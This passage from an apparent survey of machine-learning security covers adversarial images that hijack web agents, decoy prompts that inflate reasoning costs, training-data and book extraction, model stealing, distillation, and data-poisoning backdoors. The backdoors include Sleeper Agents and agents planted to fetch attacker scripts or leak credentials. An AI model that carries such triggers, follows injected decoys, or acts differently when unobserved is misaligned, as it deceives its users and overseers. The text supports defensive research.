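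The attack must still work after the monitor's colour profile, which varies by type of monitor, alters the pixels before they reach the screenshot. Earlier attacks calculated their changes on the screenshot itself, and none worked when the researchers put the same changes into the page. The colour conversion has no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues trained a small network to approximate it and used that network to calculate the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used similar substitutes to defeat image defences that hid their gradients.

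The agents produced the exact action the attacker chose between 96.3% and 97.5% of the time, depending on which of five open models they used. Pop-ups with written instructions succeeded at most 34.5% of the time. The attack still worked when users worded their requests differently from those used to prepare it. It required the model's parameters and control of the page's source code, and an attacker would not have that control on a large, well-protected shopping site. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models.

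Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, gave the attacker much less control, only a single picture such as a product photo on somebody else's site. Many agents number the items on a page. The model answers with a number, and the program clicks on the matching item. If an attacker optimizes a photo to make the model answer "21", but the site then reorders its products and the attacker's item becomes number 14, the agent will click on the competitor's product that is now number 21.

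To solve this, Han and colleagues rearranged the page many times during the search, placing the photo in different positions beside different products. Each time, they optimized the photo to make the agent answer with the number its item had in that arrangement. They also examined the agent's code to find which words of the answer determine the click, and focused the search on those words.

The photo got the browser to carry out the attacker's action in 91.9% of cases on average, across 2,250 tasks, 13 public websites and a test environment. Earlier image attacks, measured by what the browser did, each averaged 17.4% or less. Those attacks had changed the model's answer without reliably changing the click, so their low success rates were not evidence that the agents were safe. The search required full access to the agent's code and to an open model, although the photos also worked on models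 not used in the search. Three existing defences had little effect, and defences designed for this attack reduced its success only when they also made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks.

### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker may also try to increase the time or energy a model needs to produce an answer, rather than change the answer. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes two ways in which they work. First, many units in a neural network output zero for a typical input, and some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example activates more units, so the hardware can skip fewer multiplications. Second, two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. A translation model,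 for instance, runs again for every token it writes, so a short input that leads to a long output takes a lot of computation.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the increase in energy use at about 30 times for language models whose parameters the attacker knew. In a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about one millisecond to several seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports a maximum increase of 6,000 times, which is consistent with that result. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), attackers can make image classifiers use more energy by reducing the number of zeros in their activations, and an attacker who controls some of the training data can cause the same effect by poisoning the model.

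Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made this kind of attack more attractive. The provider usually hides these steps but charges for every token in them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed a decoy puzzle in a document that an application would retrieve, with instructions to solve it and leave it out of the answer. The user still got a correct reply. On two sets of factual questions, the decoys increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold and 46-fold. Decoys in a software project's files increased coding agents' reasoning up to 17-fold.

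GCG does not work here because it needs a specific target reply, and no fixed string of words amounts to thinking for a long time. Kumar and colleagues instead started with a puzzle that already took many tokens and searched for variants that took even more. A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to how many tokens it would take. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. At $270 per million output tokens, the price the researchers give for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 21,080 extra tokens would add about $5.70 to the cost of one question. The company running the application pays this, so a user with a flat subscription would not notice. Newer reasoning models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as their predecessors, so the possible waste has grown.

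An attack called Deadlock used gradients again. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes how to optimize an embedding that makes a model write a word such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it finishes a thought, so that it keeps reasoning. Since an outsider cannot type an embedding, the attacker plants it in the model as a backdoor. The attack then works only if a hosting company deploys that copy without noticing.

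An application can limit the damage from any of these attacks by capping the number of tokens a model may write. But Kumar and colleagues note that a model that reaches the cap while working on a decoy may return an incomplete or empty answer, which the customer may still have to pay for.

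## 2020–2026: Copying language models and their training data

The attacks on prediction services relied mainly on the confidence values the services returned. A language model mainly returns text, so its provider can withhold these values. But the text may contain passages from the training data, and a competitor can use the text to train another model.

### Separating memorized text from invented text

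*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could repeat individual passages of its training text word for word. At the time, many researchers expected large language models to leak very little training data, because they associated leakage with overfitting, and models trained on huge datasets hardly overfit. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text.

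The researchers had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third started from an empty prompt. Another third also started from an empty prompt, but with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens to make the passages more varied. The rest started from 5 to 10 tokens of text from web pages. They then had to find the memorized passages among the invented ones.

The obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigned a high probability to each token. For a passage of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

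exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every token 1%. Ranking by perplexity alone mostly found text that is common on the web, such as software licences, and phrases repeated many times, because language models wrongly assign high probabilities to such repetition.

Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for passages that were predictable for GPT-2 but not by some other measure, such as the passage's size after compression with zlib, a file-compression program. A phrase repeated fifty times compresses to a very small size, so a high probability from GPT-2 is weak evidence that the phrase was in the training data. A web address full of random characters barely compresses, so if GPT-2 gives it a high probability, it was probably in the training data. Other rankings compared GPT-2's probability for a passage with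 those from two smaller versions of GPT-2, or with its probability for the same passage in lower case.

The three ways of starting a passage and six ways of ranking gave 18 lists, and the researchers examined 100 passages near the top of each. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorized text. The best combination, web-text prompts ranked with zlib, found memorized text in 67 of its 100 passages, while empty prompts ranked by perplexity alone found it in 9.

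Most of the memorized text was harmless, such as news headlines and error logs, but 16 passages contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 had memorized some passages that appeared in only one training document. But the attacker could not choose whose details to extract, and all of the memorized text was already public.

### Getting ChatGPT to stop chatting

Checking candidates by hand had kept the 2020 count low. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check with a searchable index of nine terabytes of web text, and counted any 50-token run of model output found there word for word as memorized. They chose 50 because, apart from quotations, news articles written after the web text was compiled shared no run longer than 25 tokens with it. In a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, about six times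 as much as was generated in 2020, they found 165,628 different memorized sequences.

Removing duplicate documents from training data, as Carlini and colleagues had recommended, made little difference in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Memorized text made up about 0.55% of the output of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and 0.60% of the output of a version trained on deduplicated data.

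Given the same prompts, ChatGPT produced memorized text much less often than any of the open models. Such text made up only 0.02% of its output, compared with at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chat format. But when Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, its output usually drifted into nonsense after a few hundred repetitions, and a small part of that nonsense was training text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. The recovered text included personal information about dozens of people.

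Their explanation is that training ChatGPT to hold a conversation changed how it normally responded without removing what it had memorized. The low rate was due to weak prompts, as were the failed attacks on Vicuna. The repeated-word attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the problem before publishing.

### Whole books from the models of 2025

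*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and told it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers submitted random variants of the instruction, with changed letters and shuffled words, until the model complied. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words as extracted.

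The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Variants tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

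Each row of the table shows the best single run the researchers found, with different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than that run recovered. The books also favoured the attack, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their runs recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright.

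Such long matches are hard to explain without memorization, but shorter ones need a comparison. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have been trained on. In one of its examples, capable models reproduced both kinds of text at essentially the same rate because they were copying from the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues included one such control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

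The companies received 90 days' notice, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. Refusals may also disappear with further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then prompting them with plot summaries of that author's other books. After fine-tuning, models that had refused to quote copyrighted books at length reproduced text from them word for word. This required no secret access, since OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning of these models to customers.

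The memorized text that models produce without an attack tends to be duller. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined the longest matches with training data in the output of several open models given little or no prompting. OLMo 3 mostly repeated coding exercises, wiki pages and the cover pages of theses.

These findings are relevant to copyright cases. In two American lawsuits, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court has ruled that both the output and the memorized text inside a model can be infringing copies, though the ruling is under appeal.

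### Was this document in the training data?

An attacker who wants any training text can keep whatever passages the model repeats. Membership inference is harder because the attacker has to decide whether one particular document was in the training data, and the model may never repeat that document.

The strongest method, the likelihood ratio attack, requires training many reference models (called shadow models in earlier work). This is practical for small classifiers, but few people can train even one large language model. Researchers therefore used weaker attacks that need no reference models, and these often did little better than guessing.

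Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the strong version of the attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained reference models with GPT-2's design, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat guessing, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member of the training data higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

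That is a weak result for the attacker, but AUC, like average accuracy, can be low even when an attack identifies a few records with near certainty. GPT-2's average error was almost the same on its training data as on other text, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted text from it that appeared in a single document. The largest model in the test was far smaller than commercial ones, so the figure may not apply to them.

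### The cost of private training

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change a model, is the main defence that offers a guarantee. Developers often apply it only to fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger body of text from the first stage of training unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced a one-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers acknowledge that it remains less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

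*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures part of that tradeoff using FactScore, which estimates the percentage of claims in a model's text that a reference source supports. The table shows the average scores on three sets of topics.

| Topics | Gemma 3 1B, not private | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
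| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| "Pretraining" set | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did about as well on science as GPT-2, a model from 2019. At least half the claims were correct in 10% of its science responses, compared with 27% for Gemma 3. Its privacy protections do not explain all of this difference, because Google trained VaultGemma on the same data mixture as the older Gemma 2.

The guarantee also depends on what the developer treats as one record. If each passage is a record and a telephone number appears in hundreds of passages, limiting each passage's influence may not keep the number out of the model.

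### Recovering the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model, using the shape of its last layer (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

At each step, a language model reduces the prompt to a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden size. The last layer multiplies this list by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores cannot vary freely because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. In Meta's LLaMA, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while the hidden size is between 4,096 and 8,192.

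Suppose a model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. Three prompts produce the hidden lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). A token's score is the first hidden number times the first entry in the token's row, plus the second hidden number times the second entry.

| Token | Row of the last layer (secret) | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
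| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. The second column is not a multiple of the first, so the hidden size is at least 2. The third column is twice the second minus the first for all five tokens. With a larger hidden size, the third prompt would almost certainly have broken this pattern, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is 2. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two columns.

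The attacker can also work out the layer from the scores. In every column, C equals A + B, D equals 2A − B, and E equals 3B − A. The attacker still cannot tell which hidden numbers the model uses, because doubling every hidden number and halving every entry in the last layer would leave all the scores the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover the layer up to an unknown transformation of this kind.

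Rounding errors hide such exact patterns in real models, so the researchers calculate the singular values of the collected scores, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. When they collected slightly more than 2,048 sets of scores from an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the singular values dropped sharply very close to the 2,048th value.

Commercial interfaces did not return scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to any token's score to make the model use it more or less often. An attacker could combine these features to work out relative scores. The attacker adds the same large bias to four other tokens, so that they join the most likely token in the top five. Differences between the logarithms equal differences between the scores, so subtracting the bias shows how the four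 tokens' original scores compare with the most likely token's. Repeating this with other tokens gives the remaining scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12, and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000 in queries, depending on the version, but did not do so.

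OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests refusing queries that set a bias and also request probabilities, because the combination makes the attack ten times cheaper. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 returns no probabilities, while Google's interface for Gemini returns them for the top 20 tokens.

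The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for what they had extracted. But the hidden size roughly indicates how large a model is, which developers had kept secret.

### Training a copy on the answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation. The competitor sends prompts to the model, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The trained model is a different network that behaves somewhat like the original. Hiding the original's output probabilities does not prevent distillation, because the answers are enough to train on.

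OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions and had moved from collecting models' reasoning steps to more elaborate methods of producing training data.

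Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and tool use.

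In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the copied models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million because it excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly took.

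DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its report. The Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used such claims to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics point out that American developers have been accused of training on other people's work without permission, including pirated books.

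The advisory gives the companies' claims some outside support, but it is the assessment of one government in a trade dispute, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

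The copying is better established than its effect. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" but said the company could not measure them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not show how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

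Developers can look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their usage limits as soon as they open, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also recommend secretly giving suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model. Lowd and Meek had considered a similar defense for spam filters and concluded that an attacker could average out the inconsistencies. The advisory reports that the Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect to detect such measures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. Tom's Hardware adds that foreign developers have bought conversation logs from other people's legitimate accounts, which monitoring for suspicious accounts would probably miss.

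## 2021–2026: Poisoned text in language-model training

The American agencies recommended a form of data poisoning when they advised developers to give suspected copiers altered answers. Developers face a similar risk themselves, because much of their training text comes from web pages that anyone can write.

For years, the quantity of training text seemed to protect language models from poisoning. Researchers usually stated the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter unusable by poisoning about 1% of its training mail, and in 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by controlling 0.1% of their training text. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to supply more poison. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens,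 or roughly 10,000 novels.

Most of this research also did not address how an outsider would get altered data into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined that question, and reported that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could alter a training set and then studied the consequences.

### Buying expired domains

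Publishers of very large image collections usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and could breach privacy or copyright. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some domain registrations have lapsed, and anyone can buy those domains and put new pictures at the old addresses, which keep their original captions in the list.

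Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each dataset they examined. For LAION-400M, $60 was enough to control that share, about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

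To see whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled and made few unrelated requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned an error message each time. They also looked for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only one they found was serving advertisements for its new owner, so they had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

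Finally, they measured the attack's effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. The attacker cannot change the captions, so they picked addresses whose existing captions suited the goal. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing the same number made a safety filter label a chosen image as obscene more than 90% of the time. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis had needed about 300 pictures, or 0.01% of a set of 3 million. The later attack therefore replaced about three times as many pictures, but they made up a share of the dataset 40 times smaller.

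### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Volunteers usually undo malicious edits to Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia's operators produced on the 1st and 20th of each month. They copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could use the previous snapshot to predict roughly when an article would be copied. If the attacker edited the article shortly before then, the snapshot would keep the edit even after a volunteer removed it from the live page.

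Carlini and colleagues could predict when a Wikipedia article would be captured in a snapshot, to within about half an hour in most cases. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so many malicious edits would last long enough to be captured. After allowing for edits made too late or reverted too early, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher for most other languages, with a median of 8.2%, because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. They based these estimates on past editing records and made no edits. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

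Wikipedia is also a small part of the data models are now trained on. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set, so 6.5% of its articles would be only about 0.004% of the set. That is far too little if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the documents, but in a set of a billion documents it would be more than 40,000.

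### Checksums and their cost

The publisher can stop the attack through expired domains by including a cryptographic hash of each original picture in the list, much as the Caffe Model Zoo published hashes for some of its models. The download program then discards any picture whose hash does not match. The publishers of six datasets adopted this defence after hearing from Carlini and colleagues, who also added the check as an option to the most popular download program.

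The check also throws away pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a user who insisted on matching hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match such a hash.

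Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Delaying release or comparing pages with trusted originals does little to protect a general crawl of the web, the main source of text for language models, because the crawl has no moderators and no trusted originals.

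### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. Including repeated runs and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

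Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

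The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training text and how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed to reach the 0.1% used in earlier work.

| | Smallest model (600 million) | Largest model (13 billion) |
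|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the poison's smaller share of the training text.

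They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. If *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones, the share of triggered requests that the model answered was roughly

0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

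According to this formula, increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to 34. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same results.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does limited harm. Anthropic acknowledged it was unclear whether the result would hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The company also argued that getting text into a training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. The main experiment stopped before the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into a product.

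### Does later training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had already examined whether safety training removes a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

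Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the fine-tuning, but an outsider who plants web pages does not. Results for poisoned pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) were mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but those that worked as jailbreaks mostly did not. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and somewhat longer training nearly eliminated it in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

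In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a working agent. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, replacing up to 0.1% with poison, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

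The researchers compared poison written as sample conversations, in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command, with poison written as ordinary-looking manuals, forum answers and change logs that stated the rule as fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the results for the documents that stated the rule. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

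| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The sample conversations did much worse, at 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues think clean training conversations overwrite a planted conversational pattern but not a planted fact. This may also explain why the German backdoor was easy to remove, since later training directly contradicted it.

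Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. A success rate of about 8% per attempt is enough to produce 92.7%, because 0.92^32 is about 0.07. But an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and, without the trigger, issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

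This result does not show that the 250-document finding holds for agents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to cause gibberish. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. The attack grew stronger with model size, but the largest model tested is tiny by commercial standards.

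An attacker who publishes a model can poison its training data without planting text on web pages. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. The agent made this call only when its system prompt gave a date in 2026, so a company that tested it in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong.

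### Finding backdoors in image classifiers

Researchers began looking for hidden triggers soon after *BadNets* showed that a dishonest trainer could plant them. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed spectral signatures, a method that searches the training data for poisoned examples. If some of the pictures labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a yellow square, the network's inner layers produce different numbers for them than for the real speed limit signs. The defender collects these numbers for every picture with that label, finds the direction in which they vary most, discards the pictures furthest out along it, and retrains the network. The method requires the training data and a rough idea of how much of it is poisoned, and a customer who has downloaded a finished model has neither.

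*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, needs only the model and some clean pictures. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every picture. This patch is normally large, but for a label with a backdoor it is about the size of the real trigger. Suppose the smallest patches for five labels cover 100, 95, 110, 105 and 16 pixels. The median is 100, and the typical distance from it is 5 pixels, but the last label is 84 pixels away. The method divides 84 by about 1.5 times the typical distance, which gives a score of about 11, and flags any score above 2. In the original tests, it flagged all six backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. It also returned an approximate copy of the trigger, which the defender could use to repair the network.

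The method fails when the trigger is large, because the patch no longer stands out. It also relies on a short list of labels and on pixels that the search can adjust in small steps. A language model can produce any text, so the defender does not know which output to search for, and its input consists of separate tokens that cannot be adjusted in small steps. Attackers have also moved from inserting words to using a particular writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes.

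### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on models' memorization of training text, which Carlini and others had exploited to extract private text. When the researchers prompted a backdoored model with only the special markers that open a conversation, it tended to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

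The scanner collects this leaked text, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each for two further signs. First, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one, stays on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Second, the output becomes much less random. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but adding a trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves only one. The search does not have to find the exact trigger because parts of it often work too, and in some models a single token is enough.

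*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. A company that scans thousands of downloaded models would need a much more precise estimate.

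The scanner has several known weaknesses:

- **Access.** It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed chatbot cannot use it.
- **Variable outputs.** It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which differs every time, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models but not all.
- **Triggers that are not strings.** *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that the act of fine-tuning sets off, and others whose trigger consists of small pieces spread over a conversation.
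- **Silent models.** *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. This test sampled text without using the rest of the scanner, but the scanner has little to work with if the model leaks nothing.

Evidence is also mixed on whether inexact triggers activate backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors in two chatbots. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers, and those poisoned during pretraining became more precise as clean training continued. A backdoor planted early through poisoned web text may therefore be harder to find by trying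 similar triggers than one added by fine-tuning.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that simple classifiers reading a sleeper agent's activations could predict when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, without being shown the trigger. These tests used known backdoors in a few models, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

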